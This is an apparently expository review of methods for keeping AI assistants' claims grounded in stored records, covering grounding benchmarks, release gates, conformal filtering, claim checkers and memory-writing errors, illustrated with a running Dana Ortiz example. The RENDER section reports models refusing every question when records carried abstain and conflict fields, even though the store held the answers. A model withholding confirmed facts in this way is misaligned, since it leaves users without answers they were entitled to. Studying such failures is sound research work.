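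He and colleagues summarise the first of these figures by saying that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. That overstates the problem, because an answer in the full setting also fails if it omits a single claim, even if it adds nothing ungrounded. In the partial tasks, where only additions count against the model, at least 30% of answers still contained something the list did not support. He and colleagues also define support more narrowly than entailment, by requiring an output claim to mean the same as some claim on the list. Dana Ortiz's fire training, which follows from two records together, could therefore count as an addition.

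### Training a model to add nothing

He and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, to keep to the list, producing PIC-LM. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on examples in which the answer already matched its claims closely. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid, and found an efficient way to produce the pairs.

One method starts with an instruction, a list of claims, and a good answer that uses all of them. Some claims are then deleted at random, and the partly trained model writes a new answer from the shorter list. Which answer is better depends on the list. The original is better with the full list because the new answer leaves things out, but the new answer is better with the shorter list because the original contains claims that no longer have support. For example, if the claim about fire training in Porto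 were deleted, an answer that mentioned the training would become wrong even though its text stayed the same.

Choosing between the two versions at random would teach the model to follow the list, but it could also teach it to prefer answers that barely address the question. He and colleagues therefore measure how well each answer suits the instruction $I$ alone. A reference model computes

$$d = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(y_{\text{orig}} \mid I)}{L} - \frac{\log p(y_{\text{new}} \mid I)}{L}\right)$$

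over the last $L$ tokens of each answer, where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A high $d$ means that the original answer fits the instruction much better, which suggests that the deleted claims mattered. Whether $d$ exceeds a set threshold determines which version goes into the training data.

Average $F_1$ on the full tasks rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, and average support precision on the partial tasks rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. PIC-LM, which has 8 billion parameters, beat every other open model in the comparison, including some with 70 billion. This is good evidence that unsupported claims come partly from a tendency that training can change, rather than only from a lack of ability.

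A 93.3% support rate is still well short of a guarantee, because about one claim in fifteen lacks support. If unsupported claims occurred independently, about half of ten-claim answers would contain at least one.

PIC-LM also improved accuracy when the claims came from other sources. With claims taken from retrieved documents, it raised the exact-match score on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, from 52.5% to 61.5%. In another pipeline, a model drafted claims about people's birthplaces and checked them before the final answer, and factual precision rose from 65.9% to 86.0%.

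### Keeping the facts out of the weights

PIC-LM's weights still contain what Llama learned about the world. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to keep facts out of the model's weights. Their Limited Memory Language Models learn from the start of training to look up facts about entities in a database.

GPT-4o first marked up 1,000 documents with lookups. A sentence giving Napoleon's birth date, for instance, gets a query for the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date", followed by the value. Zhao and colleagues discarded the worst tenth of this markup and used the rest to train a smaller model, which then marked up the whole training corpus, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The values it extracted became a database of 54.6 million facts.

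Training on this text differs from ordinary training in one respect. A model normally learns by adjusting its weights to make each next token more probable. Here the loss, the quantity that training reduces, skips the looked-up values:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The factor $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a value, such as a date, and 1 for nearly all others. The model is therefore trained to write the query and to continue after the value, but not to produce the value. When it later writes for a user, it writes a query, a program fetches the value, and the model continues from there.

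These models predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than models of the same size trained on the same corpus without lookups, and did about as well on five tests of general language understanding. One with 382 million parameters matched the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which is about eighteen times larger. An operator can also make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry.

The most useful property for an assistant tied to its store is that a missing fact causes a lookup to fail, which a program can detect. An ordinary model gives no such signal when it fills a gap from its weights. But the method covers only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The model could still give an unsupported reason for Dana Ortiz's transfer in the surrounding prose, without a lookup. The search also accepts approximate matches, so a query could return the value of a similarly named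 entity. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on small models, so it is not yet known whether a frontier model could be trained this way without losing abilities that depend on broad knowledge.

### Two leaderboards that disagree

Developers choosing among existing models usually consult a public leaderboard, and two of them measure how well models keep to supplied text.

Each test item in Google's FACTS Grounding has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read the whole answer and mark it accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. They also disqualify evasive answers, because otherwise a model could score well by saying very little.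 For example, a model asked to summarise why revenue fell in the third quarter might reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, but the reply does not answer the request, so it is disqualified and counts as inaccurate.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs the other leaderboard. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles in at most a fifth of the original length and are instructed not to infer anything. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara excludes articles that a model refuses to summarise from that model's hallucination rate, and separately reports the share of articles it answered.

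Researchers at Vectara built a second leaderboard because they saw limitations in existing hallucination detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes its judge, FaithJudge, a language model given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The leaderboard covers question answering and writing from structured data as well as summaries.

The table lists published results for models that appear in at least one of FACTS, HHEM and FaithJudge. The FACTS figures date from December 2025, the HHEM figures from the launch of Vectara's new dataset in late 2025, and the FaithJudge figures from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). Newer models have since come out. Higher figures are better for FACTS, and lower figures are better for HHEM and FaithJudge.

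| Model | FACTS Grounding v2, % accurate | HHEM, % hallucinated | FaithJudge, % hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | – | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | – | 6.26 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | over 10 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | over 10 | – |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | over 10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | – | 11.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 3.3 | – |

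Gemini 3 Pro's score on FACTS was within the margin of error of the second-placed model's, but Gemini 3 Pro did not make Vectara's top 25. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked first there.

The tasks explain some of this. A long answer makes more claims than a short summary, and on FACTS a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If 1% of claims lack support and errors are independent, about 10% of ten-claim answers will fail, compared with 39% of fifty-claim answers. A model that writes long answers can therefore score worse than one that writes short answers, even if both have the same error rate per claim. Vectara also tells models not to infer. Many of the models that did badly there are built to reason before they answer, and they may draw conclusions that the detector rejects, though Vectara has not tested that explanation.

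The judges differ as well. Language models tend to favour their own output, so Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies. Models from those two companies still took the top four places on FACTS Grounding. Self-preference can't explain the whole ranking, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last, but it could affect the order of models with close scores. Scores from different years also can't be compared if the judges changed. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, the best model scored 83.6%. The second version kept the same prompts but used judges that were better at spotting ungrounded answers, so the lower scores since then don't mean that models got worse.

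News reports and model announcements often quote the FACTS Score, which Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) defines as the average of four tests: grounding, trivia from memory, web search, and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score, 68.8%, but came fourth on grounding. o3 was fifth overall and fourteenth of fifteen on grounding. An operator who wants a model that keeps to its records should look only at the grounding column, and preferably also test the candidates on the operator's own store.

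### The same conversation in four forms

Both leaderboards give every model the same documents, but an assistant's designer also chooses what form the records take. *RENDER* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that choice matters, using 500 questions about long conversations and nine commercial models. Each model received the conversations in four forms modelled on existing products: short memory entries in plain English, session summaries, typed records with named fields, and the raw conversation.

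If a user moved from Boston to Denver, a plain entry might read "User lives in Denver (moved from Boston)", while a typed record might hold only the value "Denver" in a city field. Each model's accuracy differed by 24.6 to 48.8 percentage points between the best and worst forms of record. Summaries gave the lowest accuracy, at 4.4% to 10.6%. Plain entries gave higher accuracy than the raw conversation for seven of the nine models.

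Wording accounts for only part of that spread, because the four forms did not carry the same information. The summaries kept only the first few turns of each session, so many had lost the answer, while the raw conversation included everything. The fairest comparison is between the plain entries and the typed records, since both drew on up to five turns that were known to contain the answer. No model scored above 33.0% with typed records, while three scored between 45.4% and 53.4% with plain entries, a difference of at least 12 points for each of the three. The gap was smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions about written passages, where plain entries scored 69.8% and typed records 62.7%.

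Si and colleagues counted correct answers rather than grounded ones, so a model could score low without inventing anything. Much of the variation came from refusals. In a separate experiment, they put the answer in a formal record with extra fields for unresolved conflicts and for whether to abstain, and three models refused every question. One of them, GPT-5.2 Pro, rose from 0% to 77.0% when the same answer came in a shorter prompt without those fields. Adding warnings to make a model more careful can make it withhold facts the store confirms.

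Some refusals were right, however, because the record contained only references to the relevant turns and not their text. Most models declined in these cases. Gemini 3 Flash answered 22% of the questions whose records left the answer unresolved, and got none of them right. The scoring gave no credit for declining in such cases, and neither an overall accuracy figure nor Vectara's answer rate would distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. An operator needs to count refusals when the store had the answer separately from answers when it didn't.

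### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve cases and statutes from the companies' own databases. They separated errors from refusals by counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it refused or gave no valid source.

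The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, although some of the companies had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations or as free of hallucinated citations. GPT-4, working without the databases, did worse, so retrieval helped. One Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, had a hallucination rate at the low end of this range, partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

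Their definition combines two kinds of failure that need different remedies. A Thomson Reuters tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that they do not contain. That claim was ungrounded, and a check against the text of the rules would have caught it. The LexisNexis tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that test, so a check against that decision alone would have passed the answer.

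## Can unsupported claims be caught before the text is released?

A release gate could have stopped some of the legal research tools' false statements before a user read them. The gate searches the store for records relevant to each claim in the draft, and a claim-level judge checks the claim against those records. The system can then release the claim, repair it, drop it, or refuse to answer.

*RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents from private data, runs this loop on every section it drafts. A filter first removes sentences that are only transitions, and a small language model splits the rest into claims. The system fetches the closest passages for each claim. An entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, then checks whether those passages support the claim. If too few claims are supported, the system turns the unsupported ones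 into search queries, fetches more evidence, and has a second model rewrite only the sentences that failed.

The section passes when the share of supported claims reaches a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.9$, a section of 20 claims could pass with two unsupported ones. The closed-world rule requires either $\tau = 1$ or a last step that removes any claims that are still unsupported.

### One draft through the gate

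Suppose a user asks why Dana Ortiz moved to Porto and whether she can approve refunds. The model drafts: "Dana Ortiz moved to Porto on 1 June 2026 following a promotion. She completed fire training in October and can approve refunds."

| Claim | Records found | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Ortiz moved to Porto on 1 June 2026 | 2 | Supported | Release |
| She moved following a promotion | None | Not established | Drop, and tell the user that the records give no reason |
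| She completed fire training in October 2026 | 2 and 4 | Supported | Release |
| She can approve refunds | 3 | Contradicted | Repair from record 3 |

The revised answer reads: "Dana Ortiz moved to Porto on 1 June 2026. The records give no reason for the move. She completed fire training in October and is not authorised to approve refunds." The gate has to check this version too, because the model can add new claims when it rewrites a sentence.

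Splitting can go wrong. If the program overlooks the phrase "following a promotion", the judge never sees that claim and the user does.

The search can also fail. The claim about fire training needs records 2 and 4 together, and if the search returned only record 4, nothing would connect Ortiz with Porto. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a checker for spoken legal and clinical claims, gave the right verdict on 80.1% of 141 test claims. In 23 of its 28 errors, it answered that the sources did not cover a claim when they did, and 13 of those 23 followed a failed search. Under the closed-world rule, 16 of the 23 would do no harm, because the sources contradicted those claims and a gate would reject them either way. The other seven were supported claims that a gate would have withheld. The remaining five errors were more serious, and the same model made 20 of that kind without search.

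Whether a model corrects an unsupported claim depends on what the gate sends back to it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports 512 trials with each of two tool-using models, one Qwen and one Gemma. The Qwen model ended with an unsupported claim in 33 trials, and the Gemma model never did. The Qwen model corrected all 33 claims when given evidence against them, and changed none after a reply that contained no information. This is a small set of errors from one model, but it suggests that the gate should return record 3 itself rather than a request to check the answer. The promotion claim is harder to repair this way because there is no record for the gate to send, so dropping the claim is probably safer.

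### Checking declared fields instead of prose

In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) built a gate that uses ordinary code instead of a judge. In his test application, an optimisation program chooses the best one to three credit cards for a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The program outputs its evidence as numbered items of different types. One type gives the best card for a category such as dining, and another gives the spending at which a card's annual fee pays for itself.

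The model must return each claim as a sentence, along with fields that declare the claim's type and the evidence identifiers, entities and numbers it relies on. The code then runs four checks on those fields.

| Check | Condition for passing | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence identifier | Every cited identifier exists in the program's output | The model invents an identifier |
| Entity | Every declared name is on the allowed list | A comparison names a card that is not on the list |
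| Number | Every declared number exactly matches an allowed string | The model declares a 4% cashback rate that is not in the evidence |
| Claim type | The claim cites the type of evidence that its own type requires | A comparison cites no evidence about the best card for a category |

The four checks take about nine millionths of a second for a typical answer with 14 claims. If any claims fail, the model receives the error messages and submits a new list. The gate keeps whichever list has fewer failures, and the user sees only the claims that pass.

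Gupta tested 50 spending profiles with three goals and three models, for a total of 450 combinations. He ran a matched pair of prompts for each combination, one with the full evidence and one with only a summary of the result. He did this once without repair and once with one repair pass. The table shows the results for the full-evidence prompts.

| Model | Claims passing, no repair | Claims passing, one repair | Verified claims per answer, no repair | Change after repair |
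|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | −0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | −0.47 |

Repair clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate, but its gain in verified claims was within the margin of error. Llama's gain in pass rate was also within the margin of error. Sonnet's pass rate rose slightly, but the user received 0.47 fewer verified claims per answer because Sonnet submitted fewer claims the second time, about 12.3 per answer compared with 13.7. A second repair pass brought Sonnet no clear gain.

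Pass rates are also misleading when models have different amounts of evidence. Without repair, GPT-4o-mini passed more often with only the summary (26.1%) than with the full evidence (19.7%), because it made fewer claims that could fail. The summary version still gave the user fewer verified claims, averaging 1.29 per answer.

Before repair, the gate rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. After repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failing claims broke the claim-type rule, which sets the type of evidence each type of claim needs, and only one of them also had a bad number. In a smaller rerun across the three models, 138 of 139 claims that broke this rule did cite evidence, but of the wrong type. The original prompt never listed the required types, so the models first saw them in the error messages. Much of the rejection rate therefore measures compliance with this rule rather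 than hallucination. The rule isn't arbitrary, though. In a small study, at least two of three raters agreed with the gate on 22 of 25 such rejections.

The number check also rejects some correct claims because it compares numbers as strings. It rejected one sentence with the right dollar amounts because the model had declared 6000.0 where the list had 6000.00.

The opposite error, passing an unsupported claim, matters more for an operator who wants only supported claims. The code checks the fields that the model declares, not the sentence that the user will see. A model could declare record 2, "Dana Ortiz", "Porto" and "1 June 2026", and write that she moved to Porto on 1 June 2026 after a promotion. Every declared field would pass, and the promotion would go unchecked. Gupta found a real case in which the sentence mentioned "general purchases", a phrase that was not on the allowed list,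 but the model had left the fields empty, so the code had nothing to check. He states that the gate guarantees the structure of a claim but not the faithfulness of its prose. Using templates to write each sentence from the declared fields would close this gap, but Gupta did not compare his system with that approach.

### Which records may count as support

VERITYGATE's checks accept any item in the evidence, which is reasonable when one program computed all of it. An agent's saved notes come from more varied sources. He and Yu propose a gate that releases a statement about the agent, its user or a named relationship only if the records supporting it have an acceptable origin.

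Every item in He and Yu's store has a role and links to the items it came from. If a manager writes that Ortiz was promoted, the store can record the manager's statement as an attributed report, but it cannot record the promotion as an observed event. If a model guesses from the transfer that Ortiz was promoted, the guess is stored as a hypothesis, and no item that depends on it can become a report or an observed event. They call this typed provenance.

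The links also show whether two records are independent. Follow the links from a record $u$ back to the original sources that the policy recognises, and call that set $R_u$. Two records count as independent only if

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \quad R_v \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

Suppose the policy requires two independent sources for a claim that someone was promoted, and the store has a meeting summary and a profile note that both mention the promotion. If both records came from the same email, they count as one source and the claim fails, although a check that only counted records would have passed it.

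For each claim in a draft, the gate checks whether the store supports the claim, has no qualifying support for it, or has lost access to a needed record. It also flags records that conflict, have expired, or can't be disclosed to this recipient. A claim passes only if it exactly matches a supported one and meets the rules on dates and disclosure.

He and Yu prove that every covered statement the gate releases satisfies these rules, under the following assumptions.

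| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The gate reads a definite version of the accepted records | It relies on an entry that nobody approved |
| Every link leads to an exact version of a record or to a notice that the record is unavailable | A claim rests on text that someone has since changed |
| The policies are authenticated and have fixed versions | Someone loosens a rule unnoticed |
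| All governed output passes through the gate | The agent puts the promotion claim in an email that bypasses it |
| The gate finds every covered claim and can tell statements of fact from statements about what the store holds | "Following a promotion" slips through inside a longer sentence |
| The checks for matching, qualifications and disclosure are correct | The gate matches "can approve refunds" with record 3 |
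| The gate determines support correctly, and does so again when someone withdraws a source | A claim keeps its support after the company retracts the record |
| Replies about missing or restricted records reveal only what the recipient may learn | A refusal reveals that a confidential file exists |
| Every revised draft goes through the whole process again | The rewrite adds an unsupported reason |
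| The gate correctly handles changes to the store made while the model was writing | The user gets an office that is already out of date |

Given these assumptions, the proof is short, since a statement can be released only after passing each check. Meeting the assumptions is harder, especially the one that every claim is found. Extraction from free text can miss claims that a sentence presupposes or implies, as He and Yu acknowledge. Templates avoid this problem for the fields they cover.

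They also ran their code on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, releasing the claim without qualification would have been unsafe, for example because a permission had expired or because several records shared one source. The gate blocked 17 of these and returned a notice for the other two that the records conflicted. It released all five supported claims. A rule that accepted everything released all 19 unsafe ones, and a rule that checked only source labels released 18.

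He and Yu did not test any language model end to end. The test cases were already in structured form, so the code never had to find a claim in a sentence, and He and Yu wrote both the rules and the expected answers. The results show that the code follows its specification on these cases, but not how many unsupported claims would get past the gate in a real conversation.

### Setting a threshold from labelled answers

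Many judges output a score rather than a verdict, so someone has to set a threshold for accepting a claim. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that bounds the error rate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the basic rule to Mohri and Hashimoto (2024).

The operator collects $n$ past answers, splits them into claims, scores every claim, and labels each one correct or incorrect. For an operator who wants only supported claims, "correct" can mean that the store supports the claim. Each answer $i$ then has a lowest safe threshold:

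$$s_i = \min\{\tau : \text{every claim in answer } i \text{ that scores above } \tau \text{ is correct}\}$$

Suppose the claims in an answer about Ortiz score 0.95 for the transfer, 0.80 for the promotion and 0.70 for the fire training. Only the promotion is unsupported. The lowest threshold that removes it is 0.80, which also removes the correct claim about the fire training.

To keep the share of answers with any incorrect claim at or below $\alpha$, the operator sorts the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th. A new answer has its own unknown lowest safe threshold. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th threshold is therefore at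 least 90%.

The method works with any scorer, because a poor one leads to a higher threshold and leaves fewer claims. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so answers about transfers might be right 99% of the time and answers about permissions much less often. *Conformal Policy Control* describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

The argument also depends on the new answers resembling the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* They used biographies, mathematics problems and questions people typed into a search engine, and always gave the model a reference text.

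In one test, researchers set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, but only by discarding many correct claims.

In another test, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as that share rose. It returned to the target only when enough false claims were also added to the calibration answers, and then many more answers came out empty. An operator would have to know the rate of false claims in advance, and that rate can change with a new model or a new kind of question.

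Smaller changes can also undermine the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that this happened in tests on eight small models when the temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) or the numerical precision of the weights changed, even though the questions stayed the same. A company that compresses its model to save money should therefore label new answers and set the threshold again.

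### Checkers in use

A gate has to check every claim in every answer, so speed and price matter. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models filtered at least as well as large language models. They report that the small models used over 100 times less computation, but their figures for processing 2,000 tokens show only about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b, one of the models they tested.

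HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) is a checker with 4 billion parameters that reads a document and a claim, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", and justifies the label by citing the document. For the training data, a language model wrote a supported or unsupported claim for each of 86,024 web documents. A large model and a very small one then judged each claim, and HalluGuard learned to prefer the large model's response. Turning off its step-by-step reasoning cut its average score on a collection of 11 test sets from 75.7% to 67.6%, so the higher score requires longer output, which offsets part of the computation saved by using a small model.

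On RAGTruth, a test set of claims from retrieval systems, HalluGuard produced the following results.

| | Flagged as hallucinated | Passed as grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 984 | 282 |
| Grounded claims | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard caught 78% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 9% of the grounded ones. But grounded claims were about twelve times as common, so 59% of the claims it flagged were grounded. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove more grounded claims than hallucinated ones, and about 2% of the remaining claims would still be hallucinated. Bergeron and colleagues recommend using HalluGuard to support human decisions, not as a fully autonomous system.

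Larger models also let unsupported claims through. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial checker that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 labelled claims. They nearly tied on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, with 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. However, Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. This difference matters most for a gate, and the balanced accuracy figures don't show it. Astra did little reasoning in this test, but a higher reasoning setting lowered the share it passed only to 13.1%.

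Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, also tried sending Astra only the claims for which Jev's verdict was uncertain. This cost $2.92 per thousand and matched Astra's balanced accuracy, but it still passed 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked about as well.

Operators can also pay for a service that checks claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes an interface that takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts, called facts. In less than half a second, it returns citations for each claim and a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the fraction of claims that the facts support. The operator sets the minimum confidence for citing a fact, which is 0.6 by default.

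The interface treats each sentence as one claim and requires the facts to support all of it. In Google's example, the facts describe the film *Titanic*. The answer's first sentence says that James Cameron directed it, and the second says "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The second sentence gets no citation, although Winslet did star in the film, and the whole answer scores 0.54. This applies the closed-world rule to whole sentences, so if one detail is wrong, the user also loses the rest of the sentence.

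The overall score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release an answer. If it equaled the fraction of supported sentences, a 20-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence would still score 0.95. Google also offers a separate score for each claim, and a gate should use that instead. The interface skips sentences it classifies as not needing support, such as "Here is what I found," so a factual sentence misclassified this way would not be checked.

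### How much of the answer survives?

A gate that deletes every claim never releases an unsupported one. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual measure of conformal filtering counts an empty answer as correct, so such a gate would score well. They therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it was enough to answer the question. At high targets, the filtered answers were often empty or too vague to be useful.

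In VERITYGATE, the share of answers with no verified claim left after one repair pass depended heavily on which model wrote the draft. It was 24.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.3% for Sonnet. Gupta suggests setting a minimum number of claims and using a template when an answer has fewer.

Repairing flagged claims can preserve much of the content that deleting them would remove. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three treatments of the same 916 answers. A checker had flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers.

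| Treatment of flagged claims | Claims kept | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them all | 4,912 | 62.0% |
| Replace them with text from the source where possible | 5,678 | 71.6% |
| Rewrite them and check again, with source text as a fallback | 6,284 | 79.3% |

Rewriting recovered nearly half of the flagged claims, which is a strong reason not to delete them immediately. The second check was still necessary because it accepted only 913 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites. The counts include any unsupported claims that the checker missed, and a rewritten claim may no longer contain the information the user needed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends that tests of revision report both how many claims gained support and how much of the original answer's supported content survived.

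A system can also choose among whole drafts instead of cutting pieces out of one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) had a model write 20 drafts for each prompt and scored the claims in each. A draft qualifies if the product of its claim scores reaches a threshold set on labelled data. With the scores from the Ortiz example, the full draft gets 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.53, while a draft that never mentions a promotion gets 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A threshold of 0.6 would allow only the second, which reads naturally because nothing was cut from it. "I don't know" always qualifies, so the system can decline to answer when every draft is poor.

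Choosing among drafts and ordinary conformal filtering both met their targets for correctness. Ordinary filtering removed claims from nearly every answer, while choosing among drafts left answers to easy questions whole but refused more of the hard questions. On biographies, a language-model judge rated choosing among drafts higher when refusals were excluded. When refusals were included, it rated ordinary filtering higher, because a shortened biography still told the reader something. On mathematics problems, ordinary filtering left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, and choosing among drafts did better. A solution with a missing step may be useless, but most of what the store confirms about Dana Ortiz would still be useful if the gate removed one fact.

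## What makes a stored record reliable enough to support a claim?

A release gate can stop the claim that Dana Ortiz moved "following a promotion" because there is no record of one. But suppose a colleague once told the assistant, "I think Dana got a promotion when she went to Porto," and the assistant saved this as "Dana Ortiz received a promotion on 1 June 2026." Even a perfect judge would now pass the claim, because it matches a record. The error occurred when the assistant saved a guess as a fact. An agent that writes its own records therefore also needs a check, at the time of writing, that each new record follows from its source material.

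### How an agent writes a memory

A language model usually creates an agent's memory records from a conversation. It extracts statements that seem worth keeping, shortens or summarises them, merges them with what the store already holds, and saves the result. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems that vary this process. MemoryBank summarises each session. Mem0 extracts facts from each exchange, then uses a model to compare each new fact with similar stored ones and decide whether to add, update or delete. A-Mem links each new note to its five nearest neighbours and may rewrite the context saved with those neighbours.

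Meaning can change at each step. In the promotion example, extraction dropped "I think" and added a date. An (2026) points out in *Fidelity Before Structure* that a summary can turn "Please use type hints everywhere" into "the user prefers type hints", which loses the word "everywhere". Merging can attach a detail to the wrong fact or overwrite a correct record. Saving changes no words, but if the system then discards the conversation, nobody can check the record against it.

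*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of error that begin when a record is written. The examples here apply them to the Ortiz store.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing memory | The agent never saves a relevant fact | The store has nothing about refunds, though a manager mentioned the restriction |
| Abstraction error | The record distorts the fact or loses detail | "Fire training in October 2026" becomes "some safety training" |
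| Update error | New information does not replace the old | The store still lists Ortiz in Lisbon |
| Fabricated memory | The record has no basis in the conversation | The store lists a budget role that nobody mentioned |
| Stored inference | The agent saves a weak inference as a fact | The transfer becomes a promotion |

Under the closed-world rule, a missing memory only makes the assistant withhold a true claim. A fabricated memory or a stored inference is worse because it can make the gate accept an ungrounded claim.

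Ha and colleagues sampled 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and traced each to the earliest stage that failed. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors, and people agreed with 93% of its detailed labels. When the conversation contained no answer and the system should have declined, 97.7% of the errors started when the system wrote to memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% started at retrieval. The method records only the earliest failure, so bad searches or bad reasoning may also have contributed to some of the errors that started at writing.

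### Does the conversation support the record?

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured how often an agent's records follow from its conversations. Its audit, DerivAudit, used 400 unedited records, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, a benchmark for false memories. The model that wrote each record had cited the passages it relied on. Liu and Zhao judged every record twice, first against the cited passages alone and then with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. They excluded anything said after the agent wrote the record. They also did not count older memories as independent evidence, because an earlier record of a guess could then confirm a later record of the same guess.

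To judge a record, they list its semantic obligations, which are the things that must all be true for the record to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that the user had a new job, and that the job caused the move. As under the closed-world rule, the evidence must support every obligation, but here the links between facts explicitly count as parts of the claim. A checker that split the sentence into only the move and the job could find both in the conversation without checking whether one caused the other.

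The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo records and 51.0% of the HaluMem records. Earlier passages supplied the missing support in nearly 60% of those cases, so an operator who deleted every record with inadequate citations would lose many supported ones. Between 17% and 21% of all records remained unsupported even with the wider history. Liu and Zhao left cases unresolved when their limited search might have missed the evidence. Language models produced most of the reference labels, though people agreed with 96% of a sample.

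Checking a record against the wider history can also show that it is wrong when its citations appear to support it. In one conversation, Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The agent saved that he had been learning the violin for about four months. This record passed when checked against its citations but failed when checked against the wider history. In another case, Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, and the agent saved that she was actively building it.

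Liu and Zhao then tested whether models could make these judgments before a record entered the store. They used the 391 records with clear labels, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. Each model checked the records against the citations, then against the wider history, and then against that history with the obligations listed in the prompt.

| | Citations only | Wider history | Wider history and obligations |
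|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported records admitted, Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Unsupported records admitted, Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Unsupported records admitted, Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Supported records kept, Qwen | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Supported records kept, Gemma | 83.7% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| Supported records kept, Llama | 94.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

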